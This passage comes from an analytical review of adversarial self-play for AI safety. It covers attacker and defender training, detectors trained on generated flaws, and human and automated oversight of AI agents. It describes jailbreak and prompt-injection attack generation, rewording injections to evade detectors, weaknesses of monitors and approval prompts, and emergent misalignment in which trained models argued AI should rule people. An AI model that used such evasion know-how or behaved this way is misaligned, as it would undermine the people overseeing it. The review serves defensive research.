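On average, d′ is the same for both kinds of training. By this measure, self-play made the models more suspicious than defender-only training did, but no better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. The calculation is rough, because the models refused so few harmless requests that a change of one percentage point can move d′ by 0.2 or more, and because a model can avoid giving a harmful answer without refusing. But among the versions without the conversation training, self-play had the higher d′ in all five models, by between 0.06 and 0.26. So self-play may improve discrimination a little, but much less than you would expect from the drop in attack success.

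Even this small advantage may not come from writing attacks. The test consisted of disguised requests, but the defender-only models trained on plain requests and never saw the disguised versions that the attacker wrote. The self-play models also had about 50% more training examples.

Liu and colleagues used "attacker-only" training, in which the model attacks a fixed defender, to study the attacks themselves. Their results agree with OpenAI's. After attacker-only training, 86.3% of the attacks used a single tactic, whereas no tactic accounted for more than 30% after self-play. But every trained model in Liu and colleagues' safety tables had practised defending. Testing the attacker-only model as a defender would have shown whether practice at attacking is enough to improve defence.

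### MAGIC: separate models

Wen and colleagues argue that if the attacker and defender share weights, training pushes those weights towards opposite goals. Their system, MAGIC, uses two models and trains one at a time, starting with the defender, while the other stays frozen. Because an ordinary model tends to refuse to write attacks, they first train the attacker on thousands of examples covering 20 ways of disguising a request, with reasoning written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

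MAGIC beat Self-RedTeam on most safety tests. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, disguised harmful requests succeeded 19.8% of the time against MAGIC and 44.2% against Self-RedTeam. The MAGIC model answered 96.8% of disguised harmless requests, and the Self-RedTeam model answered 98.0%. The d′ was 2.70 for MAGIC and 2.20 for Self-RedTeam, so MAGIC was better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, not just more ready to refuse.

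Separating the roles may not be why MAGIC did better. Its attacker had special preparation. The classifier that supplied MAGIC's rewards also scored this test, while the Self-RedTeam models were trained with a different one. When GPT-4o scored a set of other attacks, MAGIC still did better, though often by a smaller margin. An automated method called PAIR, in which a model keeps refining its prompt, succeeded 25.3% of the time against MAGIC and 31.9% against Self-RedTeam.

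Wen and colleagues also removed parts of MAGIC to see which ones mattered. The table gives their results for disguised requests, with d′ calculated as before.

| Training of the 7-billion Qwen model | Attack success | Harmless requests answered | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 1.88 |
| Plain harmful requests, no attacker | 12.7% | 49.6% | 1.13 |
| Prepared attacker, frozen | 12.7% | 91.6% | 2.52 |
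| Attacker without special preparation | 8.0% | 87.6% | 2.56 |
| Full MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 2.70 |

Attack success alone is a misleading way to compare full MAGIC with its reduced versions. The model trained without an attacker blocked more attacks than full MAGIC, but it refused half of the harmless requests and was worse at telling attacks from harmless requests than it had been before training. Letting the attacker learn raised d′ (a measure of how well the defender tells the two apart) from 2.52 to 2.70, mostly because the defender refused fewer harmless requests.

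*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) provides further evidence that training against a well-prepared attacker produces a better defender. When the attacker started from an ordinary model instead of one that had already learned to attack in a single message, the defender let more attacks through. The defender answered harmless requests about as often in both cases, so the difference wasn't due to a general increase in refusals. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, first posted in December 2025, also trains two models, but doesn't make one side's gain equal the other's loss. It reports a defender that is both more helpful and harder to attack.

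### Does it help to attack with the same weights?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Be Your Own Red Teamer*. They trained one model as both attacker and defender, then trained two separate models together in those roles. They tested four language models against six kinds of attack, and the single-model version had a lower attack success rate in all 24 comparisons. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, attack success ranged from 1.3% to 3.0% with a single model and from 4.9% to 7.1% with separate models.

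This is the best evidence that attacking with the same weights helps, but there are other explanations. A separate attacker develops differently and writes different attacks, so the two defenders trained on different material. The shared model may also have become more likely to refuse any prompt. Wang and colleagues trained only on harmful goals, and a defender that refused everything would have earned the full reward. They report that their shared Qwen model refused 25.3% of the safe prompts in a test of excessive caution, but they compare it with the separate models only on attacks. If the separate models refused fewer safe prompts, the advantage of sharing could come partly or wholly from a change in response bias. The paper also gives two figures for the same attack on one shared model, 5.1% in the main results and 10.1% in this comparison.

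La Malfa and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. They freeze a base model and give each role its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be trained and swapped separately. On Qwen models of three sizes, this method matched or beat Self-RedTeam on safety tests. Its attackers' success rate was also about 10% higher than that of Self-RedTeam's attackers when the two systems played each other, and about 15% higher against the same untrained model.

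They explain this by looking at how training changes shared weights. Let r be the defender's reward, which is positive when it handles a prompt well and negative when the attack succeeds. The combined update then follows the average of

r × [∇ log π(answer | attack) − ∇ log π(attack)]

Here π is the probability that the model writes a given text, and ∇ log π is the direction in which to move the weights to make that text more likely. After a successful attack, r is negative, so the update makes the harmful answer less likely and the attack more likely. Both changes act on the same weights, so each can interfere with the other. La Malfa and colleagues argue that the model then drifts towards attacks and answers that fit together, and the attacker stops searching for the defender's real weaknesses. Liu and colleagues also had to handle this conflict, and found it critical to scale the rewards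 for the two roles separately so that one model could learn from both.

Two of Self-RedTeam's creators, Mickel Liu and Natasha Jaques, co-wrote a follow-up with La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, *Reflections and Fragments* (October 2026). The paper measures the conflict in a shared model and proves that separate adapters avoid it. The proof is simple, since updates to different weights can't interfere with each other. The proof doesn't show that the resulting defender is safer, and the roles still influence each other through the conversations they produce.

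The adapter experiments are also inconclusive, because Self-RedTeam adjusts all of a model's weights, while adapter training adjusts only a small number of added ones. A fairer test would compare one adapter trained in both roles with two adapters, each trained in one role. The results from Wang and colleagues and from La Malfa and colleagues could both be right, since a model might gain from attacking but lose from interference, with the balance depending on the training method.

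No published comparison among these systems shows that training the same weights to attack helps a model defend, beyond the benefit of seeing the same attacks. An experiment could test this by taking all the attacks from a third model. Two copies of a defender would train on the same attacks in the same order, with the same rewards for defending. One copy would also learn to write attacks, while the other spent that time learning an unrelated writing task. Any difference in d′ on held-out attacks would come from learning to attack. This also avoids the problem of replaying one model's attacks to another, because neither copy would face attacks fitted to its own weaknesses.

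### New attacks

Robustness from self-play extends to attacks outside the training, but to varying degrees. A new attack may apply a familiar trick to a new task, as in GPT-5.6's held-out coding tests, or it may use a method absent from the defender's training.

Self-RedTeam trained only on single messages. Training cut PAIR's success rate against its 14-billion-weight Qwen model from 21.8% to 10.8%, even though PAIR was not used in training. The success rate of X-Teaming, which spreads a harmful request over several turns of conversation, fell only from 76% to 66%. Similarly, MAGIC's training cut the success of disguised single requests by more than two-thirds, but in its own test with X-Teaming, attackers given ten tries at each harmful goal still succeeded with 85.4% of the goals, compared with 94.9% before training. People who played Bad News also changed their ratings more for the techniques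 the game had taught.

Some attacks can't be reliably detected, however much the defender practices, if it lacks the necessary information. La Malfa and colleagues study "mosaic" attacks, in which each message is harmless by itself and only the combined answers are dangerous. They prove that a defender who sees only the current message can't always stop such attacks and still be useful. The same message may come from a harmless user, whom the defender should help, or complete an attack, and the defender can't tell which from the message alone. Remembering a fixed number of recent messages doesn't solve this in general, because the message that would reveal the attack may have come earlier.

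Training attackers and defenders on whole conversations improved both, including on harmful goals absent from training. Each trained role was tested against both trained and untrained opponents. Without the untrained opponents, a falling attack success rate during self-play could mean that the attacker had got worse, not that the defender had improved.

### The cost of learning to attack

Training a model to do one harmful thing can make it misbehave elsewhere. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked about unrelated subjects, the models sometimes gave malicious advice or argued that AI should rule over people. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is a particular worry when the attacker and defender share weights, because the model rewarded for deceiving someone in training later serves ordinary users.

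The reason given for bad behaviour in training seems to affect how widely it spreads. When Betley and colleagues changed the training prompts so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class, the wider misbehaviour did not appear. Inoculation prompting, a method from Wichers and colleagues, applies the same idea. The training prompts ask for the unwanted behaviour, so the model learns to produce it on request and is less likely to do so once developers remove the request for normal use. Despite its name, the method aims to limit what a model learns from its own bad behaviour, not to help it recognise attacks.

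Self-RedTeam may get some of the same protection, though it wasn't designed to. Its instructions describe the attacker as a red-teaming assistant for developers, so the model writes attacks because someone has asked for them. This is an inference from the work on inoculation prompting, and Liu and colleagues didn't test it. Their models showed no obvious wider damage. The Qwen model with 14 billion weights scored 78.9% on a broad knowledge test both before and after training, and its score on a truthfulness test went from 51.8% to 51.2%. But tests of refusals and general knowledge could easily fail to detect that a model had become slightly more willing to mislead its user during a long task.

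Separate weights reduce this risk for the defender, but developers still need to guard against it in the attacker. OpenAI mixed ordinary training into GPT-Red's attack practice, partly to keep GPT-Red honest. Separate weights also let a developer release the defender and keep the attacker private. If the two share weights, anyone who obtains the defender also obtains a trained attacker, and may need only the right instructions to use it.

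## Detectors trained on attacks made by a generator

The self-play defenders learned mainly to resist attacks, not to label them. Several research teams have trained detectors by having one model generate flawed or harmful items and another learn to tell them from sound ones.

### A generator as its own detector

Early support for the idea that generating helps with detecting came from Grover, a model that writes fake news articles. In *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019) trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of real news to write articles for a given headline, date and website. They then trained a slightly earlier copy of Grover as a detector, using 5,000 of Grover's articles and 5,000 written by people. The detector labelled 92% of new articles correctly, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors, and they concluded that Grover was the best defence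 against its own fake news.

Much of this lead came from Grover's larger size. The Grover that scored 92% had 1.5 billion parameters, while none of the models it was compared with in the detailed results had more than 355 million. Against the same generator, a Grover with 355 million parameters got 79.5% right, while two general-purpose language models of about that size, GPT-2 and BERT, got 70.1% and 68.0%. Among the smallest versions, Grover's lead was less than four percentage points.

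The rest of the lead probably came from traces of how Grover picks its words, which are unrelated to whether an article is false. To avoid nonsense, Grover chose each word only from the most likely candidates, for example those that together made up 96% of the probability. Human writers sometimes use a less likely word. If each of their words had an independent 96% chance of being in the likely group, only about 1.7% of 100-word passages would stay entirely within it. Text that does so is therefore almost certainly machine-written, and a detector that shares Grover's estimates of which words are likely can spot this most easily.

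Grover learned to write by predicting real articles, so it wasn't trained to fool readers either. It also needed labelled examples to become a good detector. When Zellers and colleagues gave it only a few articles from the generator it had to detect, its accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller Grover raised this to about 78%.

The claim has not held up well on other kinds of text. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) describes work by Adelani and colleagues, who used GPT-2 to write fake product reviews and found that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could detect fake reviews accurately. Newer generators may also leave fewer traces. Zellers and colleagues suspected that models trained on their own output would be harder to detect, and developers now routinely train models this way through reinforcement learning.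 Grover's success in 2019 is therefore weak evidence about what today's models can detect.

### Three detectors and their opponents

In later systems, the generator gets a reward for making the detector fail. Allamanis, Jackson-Flux and Brockschmidt (2021), in *Self-Supervised Bug Detection and Repair*, built one called BugLab for computer code. A "selector" model plants a bug in a Python function by making one small change, such as using the wrong variable, swapping two arguments, or replacing < with >. A detector then has to find the change and undo it, or report that the function has no bug. Training repeats three steps:

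1. The selector chooses five changes to a function, and the program adds the unchanged function to the set.
2. The detector trains on finding and undoing the changes.
3. The program works out which change gave the detector the most trouble, and trains the selector to choose changes like it.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SPC*, set up a similar contest over mathematical reasoning. A "sneaky generator" takes a correct step in a solution and rewrites it as a subtly wrong one. Another model then tries several times to finish the solution from each version of the step. The altered step counts as an error only if it never leads to the right answer and the original does at least 75% of the time. A critic then judges the altered step. If it spots the error, it gets a reward of +1 and the generator gets −1. If it doesn't, the rewards are reversed. The critic also judges correct steps, so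 it can't succeed by rejecting everything.

The third system trains a guard model called DuoGuard, which detects harmful content in what people and chatbots write. In *Enhancing LLM Safety Through a Theoretical Minimax Game Lens*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2025) start with about two million labelled texts. For each text, a generator writes eight new versions in a chosen language, which are supposed to stay safe or harmful like the original. The researchers add the versions that DuoGuard misclassifies to its training set and retrain it from scratch. They also train the generator to favour versions that fooled DuoGuard.

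In mathematical terms, the guard tries to minimise, and the generator to maximise, the quantity

average of [−log p(correct label | text)] − β × D

Here p is the probability the guard gives to the correct label, and D measures how far the generator has moved from its starting version. Deng and colleagues prove that this game has a Nash equilibrium and that alternating training converges to it if β is large enough. A larger β keeps the generator closer to its starting version. Their experiments used a β of 0.01, which looks far too small to meet the proof's condition, so the evidence for the method comes from its test results.

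The generator and detector have separate weights in all three systems. BugLab's two models share only a design, and SPC's are separately trained copies of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. DuoGuard's come from different model families, and its generator has 8 billion parameters while its guard has half a billion. So, as with OpenAI's defenders, any gain the detectors make comes from better training data, not from writing attacks.

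*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) trains one model, with shared weights, to plant bugs in software and repair them. This model did better than one that only repaired bugs left over from earlier rounds of self-play. The repair-only model is close to a matched-exposure control because its bugs came from the same source. But it never got fresh bugs fitted to its current weaknesses, which could explain the difference. The model is also told that there is a bug to repair, so the task doesn't test whether it can distinguish faulty code from sound code.

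### Whether chosen attacks beat random ones

BugLab most cleanly tests whether choosing attacks for their difficulty helps. Allamanis and colleagues trained one detector on bugs from the selector and another on an equal number of fresh bugs picked at random. They tested both detectors on random bugs and on 2,374 real bugs that programmers had made and later fixed. They also ran them on the repaired code, where any warning is probably a false alarm. The table gives the results for the better of their two designs.

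| Training material | Random bugs and clean code handled correctly | Real bugs found and fixed | False alarms on repaired code | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed set of random bugs | 62.4% | 20.0% | 82.2% | 0.087 |
| Fresh random bugs | 69.4% | 21.2% | 52.5% | 0.108 |
| Bugs chosen by the selector | 69.6% | 24.2% | 67.1% | 0.160 |
| Chosen bugs, plus harmless rewrites of the code | 70.3% | 26.4% | 67.4% | 0.187 |

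Training on bugs chosen for difficulty helped the detector fix three more real bugs in every 100 than training on random bugs did, but it also led to more false alarms. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision (the share of warnings that are right) and recall (the share of bugs found) at every possible cut-off. This helps distinguish better detection from a greater tendency to raise warnings. The area rose from 0.108 to 0.160, so the detector did improve. With the other design, it rose from 0.117 to 0.140, while the false alarm rate rose from 47.5% to 71.4%. Choosing bugs for difficulty made no real difference when the detector was tested on random bugs.

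Deng and colleagues report that DuoGuard had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 63.3 out of 100 when trained on the original data. Adding everything the generator wrote raised the average only to 64.1, whereas adding just the filtered texts that had fooled the guard raised it to 70.8.

This suggests that choosing the right examples matters more than having many of them, but the two sets also differed in other ways. The unfiltered set had eight versions of each text, which could have outweighed the original data in training. The filtered set also had a much larger share of the languages the guard had been trained on least. English made up 81% of the original data but only 13% of the filtered texts, so the guard may have improved mainly because it was trained on more French, German and Spanish. Training on a random sample with the same size and mix of languages would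 have tested this.

SPC does not compare training on the generator's errors with training on random errors. The untrained Qwen model judged 62.8% of steps correctly on ProcessBench, a test with equal numbers of right and wrong steps. Training on human-labelled steps, with critiques written by stronger models, raised this to 70.8%. One round of the contest raised it to 76.8%, and a second raised it to 77.7%. The last gain is small enough to be due to chance, and by then the critic had about twice as many contest examples to learn from.

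Most of the benefit in both systems apparently came from training the detector on cases it found hard, with the right answers supplied, and much less came from training the generator to deceive. In the first round, neither DuoGuard's generator nor SPC's had yet been trained to fool its opponent. DuoGuard's final score, averaged over four languages, was about 73, so if its first-round score of 70.8 is also an average over languages, the first round supplied about three-quarters of its improvement.

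A detector can train on hard cases that don't come from an opponent. *MrGuard* (2025) presents a multilingual guard model trained with reinforcement learning and a curriculum of progressively harder material. It also describes another guard, GuardReasoner, whose training selects difficult examples.

### False alarms and natural flaws

SPC's test results let readers separate discrimination from response bias. The table covers two sets of human-labelled reasoning steps, PRM800K and DeltaBench. The human labels in the critic's early training also came from PRM800K, but the test steps were new. DeltaBench contains much longer reasoning of a kind absent from the training. A false alarm is a correct step that the critic rejects.

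| Critic | Errors caught, PRM800K | False alarms, PRM800K | d′, PRM800K | Errors caught, DeltaBench | False alarms, DeltaBench | d′, DeltaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the contest | 74.2% | 32.2% | 1.11 | 64.0% | 54.1% | 0.26 |
| After one round | 86.1% | 40.6% | 1.32 | 49.3% | 31.6% | 0.46 |
| After two rounds | 76.9% | 25.2% | 1.40 | 52.8% | 31.8% | 0.54 |

Discrimination improved on both tests, but bias moved in opposite directions. After one round, the critic was more inclined to label steps wrong in PRM800K and less inclined to do so in DeltaBench. If we counted only the errors caught, the contest would seem to have made the critic worse at DeltaBench. A developer can't assume that a detector's bias on one kind of material will carry over to another.

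The wrong steps in these tests were mistakes that models had made while trying to solve problems, so the tests also show that practice on planted errors can help with detecting natural ones. But the mistakes weren't attempts to deceive, and a d′ of 0.54 is low.

The gap in performance between planted and natural flaws is much wider in code. BugLab's best detector handled about 70% of the random test correctly but fixed only about 26% of the real bugs. Some of this gap exists because programmers catch the easy bugs before anyone else sees the code. The planted bugs also have a different mix of types. Swapped arguments made up 24% of the selector's bugs and 12% of the real ones, while wrong comparisons such as < for > made up 7% and 17%. Allamanis and colleagues conclude that the selector's bugs are hard to find but not necessarily realistic.

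False alarms were even more common when the detector was run on popular Python packages, where most functions have no bug. Only 19 of its 1,000 warnings pointed to real bugs. *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors* (2022) describes the same problem in other detectors, which scored above 90% on planted bugs, but fewer than 10% of their warnings on real software were correct. The paper proposes training first on planted bugs, which are plentiful, and then on real ones.

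When attacks are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false. Suppose one item in 1,000 is an attack and a detector catches 90% of attacks. If it also flags 10% of harmless items, fewer than 1% of its warnings will be real. If it flags 1% of harmless items, about 8% of warnings will be real, and if it flags 0.1%, nearly half will be.

DuoGuard's false-alarm rate can't be determined from its published scores. F1 can also favor a guard that flags too much, since calling everything harmful would score 67 on a test where half the items are harmful. On English text, DuoGuard averaged 74.9, compared with 63.4 for Llama Guard 3, a much larger guard model. But it scored lower than Llama Guard 3 on XSTest (82.3 against 88.4), which includes many harmless requests that look dangerous. DuoGuard's original data also included the training portions of BeaverTails and ToxicChat, two of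 the tests where it had a large lead. Comparing DuoGuard with its own score before the contest is therefore fairer than comparing it with other companies' guards.

Detectors of prompt injection have more varied results. *DataSentinel* (2025) trains a detector against injections adapted to evade it. The detector's false-alarm rate was close to zero in every experiment, and it missed at most 7% of existing attacks in the main tests. The best earlier method, known-answer detection, gives a model the suspect text and a secret word to repeat, and treats a failure to repeat the word as a sign that the model followed instructions in the text instead. It had false-alarm rates of up to 10% and missed up to 21% of one type of attack. DataSentinel also stayed effective against three adaptive attacks, as long as the injected task differed from the one the user requested.

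Other detectors rely more on how an attack is worded. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested two public detectors that already missed more than half of a set of injections. When the researchers rewrote the injections to sound like innocent prose, the detectors missed most of them. But the milder versions also succeeded much less often against the model they targeted. A detector that forces attackers to weaken their attacks may be useful even when it misses them.

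*BrowseSafe++* (2026), a set of tests for AI models that read web pages, includes a version in which a program keeps revising each failed injection after studying why it failed. Tests with fixed attacks don't measure how models handle an attacker that adapts like this. *BrowseSafe++* also records whether a model that flags a page when asked to classify it still follows the injection when it reads the page during a task, so the model's detection and resistance can be compared on the same attacks.

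### Generators that repeat themselves and detectors that forget

Training rewards a generator whenever it fools the detector, so it does little to encourage new tricks while an old one works. In the self-play training of software agents, a model told simply to plant bugs made superficial one-line changes, which helped it little in learning to repair code. OpenAI and Liu and colleagues saw similar repetition in some of their attackers. A detector trained on only a few tricks may score well against its own generator but still miss attacks from other sources.

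A contest can also become too one-sided to improve the detector. After SPC's first round, the generator fooled the improved critic only 13.2% of the time. Training on data from this contest, mixed with the earlier data, lowered the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench from 76.8% to 72.0%. Chen and colleagues suspect that the critic overfitted, meaning it learned details of the training examples that didn't apply elsewhere. They reached 77.7% by instead matching the new generator with the original critic, which it fooled 32.5% of the time.

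Training on fixed attacks stops helping for a similar reason. In *CoDeL* (2026), a defence against prompt injection, the success rate of a fixed set of attacks fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds of training and later reached zero. When the attacker could also learn, its success rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. These figures measure resistance to attacks, not detection, but a detector that already catches every example in its training set also has little left to learn from it.

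Conversely, a detector trained only on the newest attacks may forget the old ones, because training no longer rewards it for catching them. Developers can guard against this by reusing data or opponents from earlier rounds. DuoGuard's training set grows with each round, and SPC's second round uses data from both rounds. *AEGIS* (2025), which alternates between improving the written instructions for an attacker and a detector, keeps a pool of the strongest attacks from earlier cycles. *CoER* (2026) reuses past opponents when training against prompt injection.

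A developer can check for forgetting by testing every version of the defender against every version of the attacker. *FORK* (2026) did this with four updates of an attacker and four of a guardrail, on 65 cases from the training set. The guardrail improved mainly in the early rounds. After that, attackers succeeded between 32.7% and 37.5% of the time on average, so the later guardrails apparently hadn't forgotten much, but they hadn't improved either. Each new attacker did better against the guardrail it faced by 1.6 to 4.7 percentage points (one to three cases). Without an attacker, the share of ordinary tasks completed stayed between 81.5% and 85.6%, so the protection didn't come from blocking everything.

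### When the planted flaw is harmless

Rewarding the generator for bugs that the detector misses can also fill the training data with wrong labels, because changes that don't affect a program's behavior are the hardest to detect. For example, Python's command for finding one piece of text inside another returns −1 if the text isn't there, and never anything lower, so changing a test for "equal to −1" into "at most −1" makes no difference. BugLab's selector could make this change, and BugLab would label the result as a bug. Allamanis and colleagues found that the detector had learned to "repair" such code, and that it often flagged numbers that were only settings, such as how many times to retry a connection.

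Training a detector only on the items it appears to get wrong increases the share of wrong labels in the new training data. Suppose 5% of generated items have the wrong label, and the detector judges 90% of all items correctly, whatever their labels. It will disagree with the label on 9.5% of items because of its own mistakes, and on another 4.5% because the label is wrong. About a third of the new training data will therefore teach the detector the wrong answer. For a detector that is right 98% of the time, the share rises to about 72%, so apparent mistakes need more checking as the detector improves.

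DuoGuard's training data include a sentence that is labelled harmful but probably isn't. The generator turned a crude English insult into a garbled German sentence about stink bugs, which the researchers added to the training set because the guard failed to flag it. They left out a clear German insult about arrogant idiots because the guard already flagged it. Deng and colleagues argue that garbled text prepares the guard for messy real messages, and they may be right about that even if this example is mislabelled.

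SPC's rule that an altered step must ruin the solution removes many harmless changes. When tested with one of the models that solved the problems, 21.5% of the first generator's attempts passed this check, rising to 33.6% with training. When the researchers trained the generator only on whether it fooled the critic, with no penalty for failing the check, its pass rate fell to 12.1%. This fits the idea that rewarding a generator for fooling the critic encourages harmless changes.

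The check wrongly counts a correct but confusing step as an error if the model never recovers from it, and it misses real errors that the model corrects. Harmful text has no comparable test. Deng and colleagues had the untrained version of their generator rate how harmful each new text was, and discarded texts whose rating didn't match the intended label. If that model misjudges a text in the same direction as the generator, the text stays in the dataset with the wrong label. Having people read a sample of the texts that fooled the guard would show how often this happens.

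## What the evidence means for people who oversee AI

People who oversee AI agents read transcripts of what the agents did, review the code they wrote, and approve or refuse actions before the agents take them. Attacks are rare, and the next one may use a trick nobody has seen. There is far too much material for people to read, so automated monitors go through it first. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand. Staff read about 50 of these, after AI models have filtered and summarised them.

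People who approve actions often have no such filter. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers answered prompts like these during a coding session. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in the session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 that it missed.

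Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic didn't publish a false-alarm rate for either them or the classifier. Ordinary users refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, their d′ was about 0.8, close to how well people tell true headlines from false ones.

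Many users stop checking altogether. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

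Reviewing finished work is also difficult. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily noticed mistakes that caused visible failures, but often missed defects that passed the available checks, while feeling highly confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that spelled out the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but were no more accurate. Both studies involved ordinary errors, and a deliberate attack would probably be harder to spot.

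### What suspicion costs when attacks are rare

Suppose an overseer judges 100,000 actions, of which 100 are attacks. The overseer has a d′ of 3, far higher than the testers' estimated score, and flags 1% of harmless actions. The z-score for 1% is −2.326, so z(H) is 3 − 2.326 = 0.674, and the hit rate is about 75%. The table shows what happens if training makes the overseer more suspicious by half a unit, or raises d′ by 0.2 without changing the false-alarm rate.

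| | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 75 | 999 | 7.0% |
| More suspicious | 88 | 3,390 | 2.5% |
| Better at telling them apart | 81 | 999 | 7.5% |

The suspicious overseer catches 13 more attacks but raises about 184 extra false alarms for each one. The more skilled overseer, whose d′ is 0.2 higher, catches six more with no extra false alarms. Sorting headlines with feedback raised people's d′ by roughly that amount. With the gain estimated for Bad News, an overseer would catch about three more attacks.

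Extra suspicion is worthwhile here if missing an attack does more than about 184 times as much harm as a false alarm. If each false alarm takes five minutes to check, the extra checking would take about 200 hours, or 15 hours for each additional attack caught. Those 15 hours are justified if the attack would have leaked a company's source code, but not if it would have deleted a file the company had backed up.

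The company also needs enough staff to check the flags. Before training, the overseer raised 1,074 flags and caught 75 attacks. If the company can still investigate only 1,074 flags and picks them at random from the suspicious overseer's 3,478, it will find about 27 attacks. If it investigates the most suspicious items first, it will find 75, the same number as before training.

False alarms do less damage when a flag prompts a second review instead of stopping the work. The second reviewer also sees a higher share of attacks, since 7% of the original overseer's flags are attacks, compared with 0.1% of all actions. However, the harmless actions that reach this reviewer are the ones that look most like attacks.

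### Does attacking AI systems make people better overseers?

A direct test would take people who had attacked AI systems and people who had only seen the same attacks, and compare how well each group picks out new attacks from among harmless transcripts. No one appears to have published such a test, either for professional red-teamers or for people who play prompt-injection games. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) uses McGuire's theory to argue that people need direct experience of AI failures as well as facts about them, but it doesn't test this. People can also experience failures without producing attacks.

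The closest data come from Tensor Trust, an online game where players write instructions for a language model guarding a virtual bank account. Players also try to trick other players' models into granting access, and they can read every attack on their own account. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *What Victims Take Away*, analysed 563,349 attack records from the game. After an attack succeeded and the player changed the defence, the success rate of closely related attacks fell 24.5 percentage points more against that player than against other defenders. The difference was 47.4 points for the identical attack and 16.5 points under the loosest definition of "related".

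This suggests that players can use an attack they have seen to repair their defences, and that the repair works best against near copies of that attack. But the main estimate comes from only 203 breaches, and players chose whether to change their defences. The result also concerns the model's resistance, not the player's ability to detect attacks, and it doesn't show whether attacking other accounts made anyone a better defender.

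The game also illustrates a risk of showing people attacks that work. Players who lost to an attack reused it against someone else within a week in 10% of cases, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but hadn't reached them. Most of the reuse came from players who were already attacking actively. The game's rules allowed reuse, but a company might want to limit which employees can see the full text of a working attack.

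Some security exercises have programmers break into deliberately vulnerable software. As with the course that made people better at writing phishing emails, doing well in these exercises doesn't show that a programmer will notice a flaw in a colleague's code. To find out, a company would have to test the programmers on unfamiliar code, only some of which is flawed.

Even if such an exercise improved code review, it might not improve how carefully people approve agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports a survey of 202 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. The difference was not significant.

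### Lessons from airport screeners

Airport screeners and radiologists also look for rare targets among many harmless images. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Outside the laboratory, miss rates have been as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

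The main cause is response bias. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more inclined to answer that there was no target, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so 1.80 may be too high.

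If overseers develop the same bias, they will lean towards calling attacks harmless. Training that makes people more suspicious, as Bad News often does, might be more useful to them than to newspaper readers, because it would offset a bias that the job creates. But nobody has tested whether that suspicion would last through weeks of reading harmless transcripts.

Feedback can make the bias worse. In the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when people received feedback after every answer. When targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find, so people learn to expect nothing. Practice sessions for overseers should therefore contain a much higher share of attacks than overseers see in their normal work.

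Airports already use threat image projection, in which software inserts pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives into images of passengers' bags (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022, *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*). Many countries require this, although some of the resulting images look unrealistic. Screeners who spot an inserted threat learn immediately that it was artificial. They also need computer-based training when they start and at intervals afterwards to keep their detection rates high, according to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*. With threat image projection, screeners practise finding threats and get feedback, but they don't produce any threats themselves.

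*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of the ordinary displays, and students got no feedback on these. Some students also saw 50 extra displays scattered among the ordinary ones, all with a T and all followed by feedback. Other students saw 50 extra displays in one burst, half of them with a T. Both methods helped students find more Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

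In later experiments, planted targets were much less helpful for finding targets that didn't resemble them. Feedback alone didn't explain the benefit. The researchers concluded that planting works by making a target seem more common, which draws attention to anything that looks like it. An overseer who practises on planted prompt injections may therefore get better at spotting similar injections but still miss a new kind of sabotage.

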